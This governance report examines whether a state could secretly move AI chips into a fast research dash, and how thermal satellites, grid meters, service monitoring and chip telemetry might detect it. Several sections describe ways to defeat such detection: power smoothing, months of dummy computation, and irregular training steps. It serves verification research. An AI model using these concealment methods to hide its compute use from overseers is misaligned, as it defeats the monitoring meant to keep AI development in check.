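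Ownership is also spread well beyond the famous laboratories. The cloud companies that supply OpenAI and Anthropic include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Google DeepMind cannot use much of the computing power Google owns, because Google rents it to other firms or needs it elsewhere. Of the two Chinese companies in Denain and Wu's comparison, MiniMax does all its research on rented cloud capacity, and Z.ai seems to do most of its research that way. A government that gave orders only to the developers would miss the companies that own much of the hardware.

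But a government would have only a handful of cloud companies to deal with. It could buy up their capacity as an ordinary customer, perhaps through a friendly developer, or compel them by law. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of others. China's National Defense Mobilization Law allows the state to requisition civilian resources once it has decided to mobilise. Nobody has tested either law on a country's AI chips, and a public order would warn rivals. A state that wanted secrecy would probably rely on money and private pressure, which work better on firms that already depend on the state.

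Combining chips from several companies would take longer than switching the chips of a single company. The new project would need access to each company's systems, a way to keep its model weights secure on other people's machines, and staff who know the different chips. This seems more likely to take weeks than days, and a government improvising under pressure might need months.

A government that planned ahead could do much of this before the dash began. It could sign contracts that let it claim capacity at short notice, pay for fast links in buildings that mostly serve customers, and have engineers rehearse large training runs at quiet times. Commercial developers have their own reasons to do all of this, since flexible data centres waste fewer chips, so an outside observer would learn little from the preparations. Once they were complete, the government could start automated researchers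 on the day it gave the order, and a large training run perhaps a week later.

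## How far could better algorithms carry a dash without new hardware?

A state that has moved its chips to research can get still more out of them by finding better algorithms. At the pace researchers have measured over the past decade or so, this would add only about 30% to a 90-day dash. It could add far more if AI systems did most of the research many times faster than people. Data from inside the leading companies suggest that AI has begun to speed up this research.

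### Ten times the efficiency or ten times the chips

The efficiency factor in effective compute is measured against an older method. If a new method gets the same result from a tenth of the computation, its efficiency is 10. The 100,000 chips can do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. With the new method, they could use that time to produce a model that used to require 3 × 10²⁷ operations, or a million chips running for 90 days.

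Huawei's site at Horinger has about a fourteenth of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Algorithms fourteen times as efficient as those used at Colossus 2 would close that gap, as long as nobody there adopted them too. Better methods usually spread soon, because researchers publish, change employers and copy what works. But a dash of a few weeks could be over before the methods spread.

The "same result" in these comparisons is often a fixed training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. A method that reduces the compute needed to reach that loss may not reduce the compute needed to run the finished model. A tenfold gain in training efficiency therefore doesn't guarantee that the same hardware can run ten times as many automated researchers.

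### How fast algorithms have been improving

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues compared more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months (with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months), which is roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. Researchers at Epoch AI later combined many benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do) and estimated a higher but broadly consistent rate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

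If algorithms improve threefold a year, a tenfold gain takes about 25 months. Over a 90-day dash they would improve by a factor of 3^(90/365), or about 1.3, and over 14 days by only 4%. Moving chips away from customers would matter much more, because it could more than double a developer's research compute within days.

These are averages, and improvements can come in large jumps. A state might start a dash because its researchers had just made a breakthrough, and it would then have the whole gain on the first day.

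The average may also not apply to every developer. Earlier work had estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient from 2012 to 2023. In late 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the best-known improvements on small models and could account for less than a factor of ten. Published results for other improvements added less than another factor of ten. Much of the remaining gain depended on scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, has a larger advantage over the older LSTM design when more computation is used. Including such effects, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of 6,930 times, most of it from the switch to transformers.

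If this result is right, better algorithms help the owner of a large cluster more than the owner of a small one, and a covert project on a few thousand scattered chips should expect slower gains than the published rates. Researchers who ran only small experiments could also miss this kind of improvement. However, the result depends heavily on one invention from 2017, and newer methods may behave differently.

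### DeepSeek-R1, January 2025

Much of the efficiency gain behind DeepSeek's R1, the usual example of an algorithmic surprise, came with an earlier model, V3, published in December 2024. V3's final training run used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for just under two months and took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek put the cost of that run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Meta had used nearly 4 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before, and V3 beat that model on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. The difference in efficiency was roughly tenfold, though part of it arose because Meta had chosen a simple design over more efficient ones.

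V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them to produce each token. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format that takes less computing power, and wrote software to compensate for the H800's chip-to-chip links, which Nvidia had slowed to comply with American export controls. Other developers had tried versions of these ideas, but DeepSeek combined them unusually well.

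R1 added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model learned to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. In an experimental version, this training raised the score on a difficult American school mathematics exam from 15.6% to 71%. OpenAI had previewed a model of this type, o1, four months earlier, but kept its method secret. DeepSeek later disclosed that the reinforcement learning for R1 and the experimental version ran on 512 H800 chips for less than two weeks. Those chips and their supporting equipment would have drawn less than a megawatt, too little for a satellite analyst to notice.

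DeepSeek owned far more hardware than that. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had acquired about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the export controls began in October 2022. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the two companies had access to around 50,000 chips from the newer Hopper generation, which includes the H800.

Officials in Washington were surprised, probably because they had expected the export controls to keep Chinese developers more than a few months behind. President Trump called the release "a wake-up call", and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day. Yet DeepSeek had described V3's methods, hardware and training cost in a public document a month before. Amodei argued soon after R1's release that V3 was about what one would expect from a good developer, given the existing trend in costs. If so, the pace of improvement was normal,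 and the surprise was that a Chinese company had kept up with it. DeepSeek also chose to publish these details, but a state attempting a dash would have good reason to keep such details secret.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

People did most of the work behind those gains. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has since studied how much AI now contributes to such work at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

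They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise them. The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

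That interval understates the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the estimate dropped to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up is much less certain. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life".

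OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers how much the company's own researchers use coding agents, how they spend their time, how much code they change and how many experiments they run. It also includes OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 agents finished, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents managed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the coding tasks for inference systems. The heaviest users ran up as much as $23,000 a day in agent costs.

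Researchers decide which tasks to hand to AI, so a success rate of 46% does not mean that AI does 46% of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) also warned that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress slower than such measures suggest. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

Both companies' figures depend on internal records that no satellite could supply. Someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the model called Mythos, and had otherwise kept to its old pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on including unreleased models, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

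Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, saying the information could help other developers move faster. A rival government would presumably want those estimates more than anything else in the study. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, so even evaluators with unusual access to the company did not verify that split.

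Anthropic's public statements lagged behind what it knew. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

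### Could research feed on itself with fixed chips?

If automated researchers find a more efficient algorithm, the same chips can run more of these researchers, or better ones, which then find the next improvement sooner. This process can continue without new hardware, but whether it speeds up or dies away depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 60 days, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 45 days, the third takes 34, and the total never passes 240 days however many follow. (Physical limits would stop the sequence at some point.) If each needs 2.5 times as much work instead, the first three take 60, 75 and 94 days, and progress slows.

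Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) call these outcomes an explosion and a fizzle in *When AI Builds AI*. Their findings come from a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Some participants expected neither outcome, because they thought people would remain essential. If people have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. People might also keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do.

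In a dash on fixed hardware, the most obvious bottleneck is experiments, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses this point to work out how productive Anthropic's researchers must have become. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

Cotra notes that training compute and algorithmic efficiency both contribute to progress. If each normally grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows 16-fold. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, or 16 × 16 = 256-fold growth. If training compute still grows only fourfold, efficiency has to grow 64-fold. Since 64 is 4³, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before. She estimates the actual figure at two to three times.

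She then assumes that research labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so progress depends on the square root of each. To make algorithms improve two to three times as fast through labour alone, researchers would need to be four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

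This is an argument for taking METR's result seriously, but it also shows how much extra labour goes to waste when the number of chips doesn't keep up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes the point with a similar formula, from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

**pace of algorithmic progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45**

Tadepalli reasons that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to buy more chips for their experiments. Counting those chips brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because Tadepalli is talking about all research compute.

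The argument rests on an incentive and a formula, whereas METR saw internal data. But Anthropic's compute bill almost quadrupled in a year. If its research compute grew as much, the formula implies that the added chips alone would make progress 1.9 times as fast. Some of that growth would only have kept progress at its old rate, since Anthropic had been adding compute in earlier years too. The effect is still large enough to make METR's 80% look too high as a guide to what AI could do with a fixed stock of chips. Anthropic achieved its doubling while its stock was growing fast, and nobody has published a comparable measurement for a developer whose stock stayed the same size.

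With research compute fixed, the formula gives progress 3.5 times as fast for ten times the labour, about 13 times as fast for a hundred times the labour, and 45 times as fast for a thousand times. Moving enough chips from serving customers to research to get 2.25 times as much research compute would speed up progress by a factor of 1.4.

The limit may be looser than this, because more efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and better researchers might need fewer experiments. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis. Gundlach and colleagues' result is evidence against a looser limit, because an improvement whose benefit appears only at large scale takes a large experiment to find.

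### Weeks, months or years

Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, fully automated AI research would take months to years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. They contrast this with the days to weeks they attribute to David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The main text of his essay, *Refining MAIM* (2025), is less specific, saying that some people find it plausible that the process could move too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond.

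The two estimates differ mainly in what they assume extra research labour can achieve when the chips for experiments are fixed. Neither side gives a calculation, so the table provides a rough one. It starts from a threefold efficiency gain a year and shows the effect of research speeding up and staying at the new speed. The last column uses Greenblatt's formula with research compute held constant.

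| Speed of algorithmic research | Efficiency gain in 14 days | Efficiency gain in 90 days | Time for a tenfold gain | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical pace | 1.04 times | 1.3 times | 25 months | 1 times |
| 3 times as fast | 1.1 times | 2.3 times | 8 months | 7 times |
| 10 times as fast | 1.5 times | 15 times | 11 weeks | 66 times |
| 30 times as fast | 3.5 times | 3,400 times | 4 weeks | 480 times |

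Nobody knows how large a gain superintelligence would require. If it required at least a tenfold gain, a dash of days to weeks would need research to go at least 30 times its normal pace. Sam Altman has spoken of doing a decade's worth of research "in a year, or a month". A decade in a year is 10 times the normal pace, as in the third row of the table. A decade in a month is 120 times the normal pace and, by the formula, would need about 6,000 times the labour.

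For the last row, the formula requires researchers who work 480 times as fast. The 500,000 agents in the earlier example would outnumber a research staff of 1,000 by 500 to one, but greater numbers are a poor substitute for speed. Cotra stresses that ten people don't get ten times as much valuable work done in an hour as one person. Many of the agents would duplicate each other's ideas or wait for the same experiments. Someone who thinks AI systems could avoid most of this waste, and learn far more from each experiment, will find weeks plausible.

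On fixed hardware, months looks like the better estimate. This also fits with *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), which notes that some economic models compress many years of progress into months. Cotra's extrapolation, which she calls naive, reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. More chips would shorten any of these estimates.

Abecassis has a stronger point about when to start timing a dash. He expects the speed-up researchers get from AI to rise smoothly, so a state could use AI openly for ordinary software development and hide only a short final stretch. That stretch might take weeks even if the whole process took a year or more. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that full automation might come too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, and say that better transparency could help states enforce earlier red lines.

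METR's study suggests how long confirmation could take. The scores began rising faster in about October 2025, and METR published its estimate in November 2026, around 13 months later. Part of the delay was that the study didn't begin until August. But even with the company's cooperation, which METR had, evaluators need results from several models before they can tell a change in trend from noise. This kind of evidence would probably arrive after a 90-day dash had ended.

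### What an outsider might notice

A better algorithm can be a few hundred lines of code. Toner and colleagues list signs that AI research is becoming automated, and most of the direct ones are inside companies. They include how a developer divides its research spending, the size and complexity of the tasks it gives to AI, how often people review the results, and how much computation the developer needs to reach a fixed training loss. The last is close to a direct measurement of algorithmic efficiency. Some companies have begun to track it, but they have little reason to show it to a foreign government.

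Hiring is easier to see. A company might stop recruiting junior research engineers because agents can do their work. Toner and colleagues warn that this signal could be slow, since a company can sideline employees well before it changes whom it hires or dismisses. In a dash of a few weeks, job advertisements might not change at all.

Anyone can test a rival's public models, and a sudden improvement or a large price cut for the same quality may point to a better algorithm. But Toner and colleagues suggest that a developer might keep its best model private for longer as automated research becomes more valuable, so public models could become less informative just as progress sped up. They also knew of no benchmarks for the most advanced research skills, such as choosing a direction for a whole research programme. Data on those skills might not appear until shortly before full automation.

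Even good data might not settle the question. At the workshop, people who expected rapid progress and people who expected a plateau could both explain away contrary evidence. Some saw a rising share of automated tasks as the start of explosive progress, while others thought it meant the easy work was coming to an end. Intelligence analysts would have the same argument with much less information. The participants agreed that an enormous acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems were put to use.

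Companies could publish more about how they develop AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a developer allocates its compute. Anthropic has published its own figures and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. Regular, verified figures from every leading developer would give rivals a baseline against which a sharp change in compute allocation would stand out. But a government that ordered a dash could stop publication on the first day. Rivals would notice, but they would have to work out whether the cause was a dash or a company protecting its trade secrets.

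## Can a change of use be seen from outside a data centre?

If a developer publishes nothing about how it uses its chips, a rival can still look for side effects. Data centres give off heat and draw electricity, and many serve customers who notice when the service gets worse. A change of use could affect all three, but how much depends mainly on what the chips were doing before. Starting up idle chips produces a lot of new heat, while switching busy chips to another job may produce almost none.

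### Heat

A data centre's cooling equipment gives off heat that shows up in infrared images, so a thermal camera can often show whether the building is running. Ordinary satellite photographs are worse at this, partly because a finished site changes little when seen from above, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. Moving fans, one of the clues at Horinger, can leave coloured blurs in these photographs. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats such blurs as strong evidence that two buildings were running. But a photograph does not show how hard the cooling system is working.

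The sharpest commercial thermal images appear to come from HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched on March 30, 2026. Its pixels are 3.5 metres across, so one of the 5.5-metre fans on Google's Omaha building would fill about two of them. According to SatVu's *Unlocking Hidden Insights*, the company can take images by day or night and revisit a site several times a week. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that it eventually wants enough satellites for 20 visits a day. Thick cloud blocks infrared light, so a cloudy week could leave an analyst with no usable images, although SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises monitoring "regardless of weather".

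Free thermal images are much coarser. HAQAST (2025), a NASA-funded research team, has tried Landsat 8 on a data centre in Atlanta. The satellite's thermal pixels are 100 metres across, and it passes over each place only every 16 days. At that scale, the building itself can confuse the measurement. According to researchers cited by Fortune (2026), much of the warming around new data centres comes from replacing vegetation with a building, which would happen with a warehouse too.

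Some companies have tried thermal imaging on working data centres. SatVu (2025) published an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, in which some chillers and transformers are warm and others are not. The image distinguishes the active parts of the site from the dormant ones, but the company gives no error rate for telling them apart. According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the image probably dates from 2023, since SatVu's first satellite failed that December. SatVu's HotSat-2 has since photographed a data centre in Abilene, Texas, and UP42's online catalogue page *SatVu* shows the image without analysis.

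The analytics firm SynMax flew a thermal drone at Abilene, where OpenAI's Stargate project has a large campus. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* reports that all the heat exchangers on two 120 MW buildings were warm, and calls this definitive evidence of live AI workloads. The images are good evidence that the buildings were running, but they cannot show that the work was AI, let alone which kind, because any computation produces heat. SynMax expects the next two buildings to warm up during testing, before they do any useful work. A foreign government would also have trouble flying a drone over a rival's most important data centre.

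Thermal satellites have been good at detecting on/off changes at other industrial sites. HotSat-2 imaged a refinery in Santiago de Cuba on April 25, 2026, two days before the Cuban government announced its restart, according to SatVu. At an American gas plant, one production line gave off no discernible heat on May 3 and was running on July 9, according to SatVu's *Hot or Not*. The gas plant images show the change convincingly, but it could have happened at any time in the 67 days between them, which is long enough for four 14-day dashes. More frequent images would shorten the delay in detecting a change to a few days.

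A partial change is harder to detect than a restart. If the air leaving a site's coolers is 14°C warmer than the air going in when the site draws 70 MW, it would be 18°C warmer at 90 MW with the same airflow. The outdoor temperature can easily change by those four degrees between two satellite passes. The cooling system may also run its fans faster as the load increases, and 29% more airflow would keep the difference at 14°C. Cooling towers make the measurement even harder because they remove much of the heat by evaporating water. An analyst might correct for some of this with weather records and many earlier images, but would get only a rough estimate of power, which would not show what the chips were doing.

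### Steady power with a fast pulse

Electricity use can reveal more than heat because it changes with the type of work. People use AI products more at some hours than others, so a site that serves them draws power in a daily and weekly pattern. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of research, contrasts this with training, which keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months. From hour to hour, a training site's power use resembles that of a large factory running around the clock.

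Training a model and serving customers produce different patterns of power use from second to second. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes how a large training run proceeds in steps. Each chip first works on its own share of the data and draws close to its maximum power. All the chips then exchange results and update the model, and their power can fall almost to idle. None can start the next step until the exchange is finished, so they all pause together. The cycle may repeat about once a second or only once in tens of seconds, and the power of a single data centre can swing by tens of megawatts. Chips that serve customers start and finish requests at different times, so the rises and falls in their power mostly cancel out.

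*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) recounts two earlier studies of power use. In 2023, Patel and colleagues examined language models across a Microsoft cloud fleet for energy planning and found systematic differences between training and inference. In 2025, Latif and colleagues measured the power signature of training on servers with eight H100 chips. Their measurements show the pattern at its source, whereas a meter outside a site with tens of thousands of chips would pick up the combined power use of many jobs and cooling equipment, drawn through the site's power supplies.

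The size of the power swings could reveal whether a developer has concentrated its research chips on a single run, which neither a chip count nor the split between customers and research would show. If 20,000 chips work on one run and the power of each falls by 700 watts during the pause, the total falls by 14 MW. Five separate runs of 4,000 chips would each swing by 2.8 MW at their own pace, and their combined swing would typically be about 2.8 × √5 ≈ 6 MW. The single run would therefore produce a larger swing from the same average power, unless the developer smoothed it out.

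### Could a meter catch a hidden training run?

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a test for this pulse that needs only one power meter for the whole site. The pulse's frequency drifts because a single slow or overheated part can hold up the entire run, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses the pulse. The test uses a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a faint signal as its frequency changes. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five-minute recordings when the operator was not hiding them, with false alarms on 1% of recordings. The meter had to take at least two readings a second.

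A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a 1% false-alarm rate would still mean about three false alarms a day at each site. Judging a whole day's recordings together works better. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of hiding a training run, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method on short recordings. The strongest variation hid training in up to 73% of them. Over a day, the method still detected at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

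In small-scale experiments, hiding this way also meant that the operator needed 93% to 267% more computation to get the same training result. If dropping customers had given a company 2.25 times as much compute for research, needing 93% more computation would reduce that to the equivalent of less than 1.2 times, and needing 267% more would leave the company worse off than before the switch.

A one-day delay would be short enough even for a 14-day dash. But these results come from simulated data centres, and the method is designed to detect training at a site that should be running inference. An alarm would add no information at a leading developer's main research site, where training runs all the time. Non-training work with a similar cycle can also set off the alarm. The method would miss a dash by automated AI researchers, because their work is nearly all inference.

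### Why the pulse is disappearing

Operators already have a commercial reason to remove the pulse, because large power swings can damage equipment. Choukse and colleagues found that most of the energy in the swings they measured was at 0.2 to 3 cycles a second, close to the natural frequencies of some generators and long transmission lines. They cite a faulty power plant in Florida that caused oscillations of about 200 MW in January 2019 until its operators disconnected the unit. The synchronised part of a large training load could exceed 200 MW.

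There are three ways to smooth the swings in power use that occur when a data centre's chips pause. Software can run pointless calculations on the chips during each pause. Nvidia's GB200 chips can do something similar in hardware, by keeping their power above a minimum. In a simulation with the minimum at 90% of rated power, this used 10.5% more energy. Batteries or capacitors in the racks waste less energy because they charge during the pauses and discharge when the chips are busy, but they cost more to install. *Impact of the AI datacenter on the nearby generation plant* (2025), which Siemens Energy prepared for the Texas grid operator, describes the danger to nearby power plants and proposes equipment outside the building to damp the swings.

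Meta has shown that the software remedy works on a large cluster. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW data centre with about 83,000 GB200 chips. Meta's smoothing program runs constantly, yields the chip when the real work needs it, and reduces performance by less than 3%. Engineers turn it on with a single setting, and Meta reports that the training pulses disappeared completely.

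Such smoothing is a serious problem for anyone trying to detect the pulse. Kimpson and colleagues normally assume that the equipment between the chips and the meter does not alter the signal, and that assumption would fail at a site with batteries. A faint pulse may remain, because Meta wanted to protect the grid and did not need to defeat a sensitive detector. But an operator can justify smoothing as protection for the grid, and a rival that saw no pulse could not tell whether there was no large training run or the equipment was hiding one.

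### Who could take the measurements

The electricity company has the best access without the owner's consent because it already meters the site. According to Choukse and colleagues, utilities compare planned and actual power use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. They may charge penalties if the difference is too large. A data centre operator may also have to warn the utility before a big change, because power plants can take from 1 to 90 minutes to respond to a jump in demand, according to NVIDIA. A national grid operator could therefore notice a large change in load on the day it happened.

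Grid data might even reveal several data centres working on the same model. In *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), engineers at Michigan State University propose comparing the readings that grid operators already receive from substations about once a second. They remove the slow changes in each site's load and calculate how much of the remaining variation the sites share, over a moving 30-second window. If all pairs of sites have the same correlation, the result is:

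**synchronisation index = (1 + (number of sites − 1) × correlation) ÷ number of sites**

Chaudhary and colleagues propose a system that uses an index of how closely data centres' loads move together. The index is 0.33 for three unrelated sites and 0.8 for three sites whose loads have a correlation of 0.7. The system adds up readings above the normal level, raises an alarm when the total gets too high, and shows which sites contributed most. On a simulated grid with three AI data centres, it separated synchronised periods from normal ones far better than chance. Shared weather or cooling cycles can also make loads move together, so the researchers would first measure what is normal for the sites.

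However, one reading a second is too slow for many training runs. It can capture a pulse that repeats every ten seconds, but not one that repeats every second, which is near the middle of the range Kimpson and colleagues used. Utilities would need more frequent readings to identify those runs reliably.

A foreign state has much less to work with, because it would have to steal the rival's meter readings or recruit someone at the utility. It might learn something from the grid, because a large oscillation in one place spreads through the connected network. Engineers can record grid frequency with small sensors plugged into wall sockets, and an embassy could host one. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites monitoring reports that have linked AI data centres to oscillations of about one cycle a second. However, tracing an oscillation to a particular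 site would take several sensors, and a faulty power plant like the one in Florida can also produce oscillations. Smoothing would also remove most of the signal before it reached the socket.

### From 70 to 90 megawatts

Suppose a rival obtains the daily power readings for a 100 MW data centre that has averaged 70 MW for months. Over three days the average rises to 90 MW and stays there. A sudden switch from inference to training would fit this pattern. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) suggests that inference sites are likely to keep spare capacity so that customers get good service. A long training run has no such need, so moving the chips to training could increase the load without any new chips.

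But several other causes fit as well, alone or together:

| Possible cause | How much of the extra 20 MW it could explain | Likely change in the daily pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Chips moved from customers to training | All | Flatter |
| Automated researchers working day and night | All | Flatter |
| More customers | All | Higher, usually with the same peaks |
| About 11,500 new 1,000-watt chips in empty racks | All | Depends on their work |
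| Higher power limits on existing chips | 3 to 12 MW | Higher, with much the same shape |
| Power smoothing | About 7 MW | Little change from hour to hour |
| Hot weather | Several megawatts | Higher in the afternoon |

The smaller figures come from ordinary engineering decisions. Ardestani and colleagues first limited Meta's chips to 960 watts each, then raised the limit to 1,020 watts after measuring how much power was available. The chips use roughly 70% of a rack's power, so the same change would add about 3 MW at a 70 MW site. Raising the limit from 960 watts to the maximum of 1,200 would add about 12 MW. Meta set aside a tenth of its power for cooling and other mechanical equipment, and found that summer demand could briefly exceed what it had planned for. A heatwave and a new power limit could together account for much of the increase.

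The daily pattern is better evidence than the average. If the site used to fall to 55 MW at night and now stays near 90 MW around the clock, neither hot weather nor a simple increase in local customers explains the change well. But the company may have started serving other continents, where people are busy while its local customers sleep, or begun using spare chips for ordinary research at night, as DeepSeek did. Analysts would want at least two weeks of earlier readings to know the site's weekly pattern, and the new pattern would have to last several days before they could rule out a passing event.

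A rival that expected this kind of scrutiny could avoid the rise in power use by running pointless calculations on its spare chips for months beforehand. When the dash began, the chips would switch to useful work and power use would stay at 90 MW. An extra 20 MW for 90 days comes to 43,200 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $3 million at $70 per megawatt-hour. That is far less than the roughly $1.5 billion in sales that a 100 MW building could lose during a 90-day dash.

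### Slower answers and tighter limits

If chips were diverted to another use, customers might notice slower answers, lower usage limits, higher prices or a smaller model than usual. A new product might arrive late. Unlike metering power, monitoring the service requires only an account, as long as the service is open to foreigners. An agency could send the same set of requests every few minutes from several countries and record the response times, refusals and quality of the answers. It could notice a sharp change within hours.

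Diverting five sixths of the serving chips, as in the earlier example, would be hard to hide. A smaller diversion might hardly show, because companies keep spare capacity for their busiest hours. If customers need at most 60 of every 100 serving chips, the company can take away a third, and the remaining 67 will be about 90% busy at the peak. Answers might come a little more slowly in the evening, but nobody would wait in a long queue. At night the company could take many more. If it took chips from its own experiments for one large training run, customers would notice nothing.

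AI companies have often run short of computing capacity without any dash. During the ChatGPT image craze of March 2025, OpenAI moved chips in the opposite direction from a dash, but someone watching only for delayed features would have raised a false alarm. A month earlier, OpenAI had initially offered its GPT-4.5 model only to its highest-paying subscribers because it lacked the chips to serve everyone else. DeepSeek stopped selling credit to developers for nearly three weeks that February because its servers were overloaded. Anthropic introduced weekly limits in August 2025 after some customers ran its coding tool around the clock.

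An AI model's answers can get worse for reasons unrelated to computing capacity. In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude had got worse, and some suspected Anthropic of saving on computing power. The company traced the problem to three bugs, but this took several weeks even with full access to its own machines. An outsider would have found it even harder to tell a bug from a diversion of chips.

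Comparing service with demand would rule out some of these explanations. If limits tighten while independent estimates of web traffic and app use rise quickly, popularity is probably the reason. If demand is flat but prices rise and the site's power use stays high overnight, a diversion becomes more plausible. Analysts could collect most of this evidence within one or two weeks, but they would still have to find out whether the chips had gone to a dash or to an ordinary training run for the company's next model.

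## Can instruments on the chips tell what they are running?

A meter outside a data centre measures thousands of chips at once, and batteries sometimes smooth out the swings in a training run's power draw before they reach it. Instruments on the chips can measure each chip separately. AI chips already measure their own power draw, temperature and memory use, because engineers need these readings, called *telemetry*, to keep the chips running. Inferring from measurements what kind of task a chip is running is called *workload classification*. Researchers can now do this accurately within seconds on chips they control, but getting trustworthy readings from a rival's chips is much harder.

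### Why training looks different

When a language model answers a customer, it processes each token once, from input to output, in a *forward pass*. Training adds two phases. In the *backward pass*, the chip calculates how changing each weight would affect the model's error, and in the *optimiser update*, it adjusts the weights. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) observed both of these phases in the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip.

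The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. A common approximation is two operations per weight for each token going forward and four going backward. For a model with 70 billion weights, that gives:

**inference: 2 × 70 billion = 140 billion operations per token**

**training: (2 + 4) × 70 billion = 420 billion operations per token**

Rahman and Tajdari, who published a study of chip telemetry in June 2026, argue that the energy needed for training puts a physical limit on concealment. Training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as running them through a finished model. An operator can spread that energy use over time but cannot avoid it without giving up the training. To apply this limit directly, though, an inspector would need to know how many tokens the chip had processed. The power level alone isn't enough to identify the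 job, because a chip running at full capacity can draw about the same power on either one.

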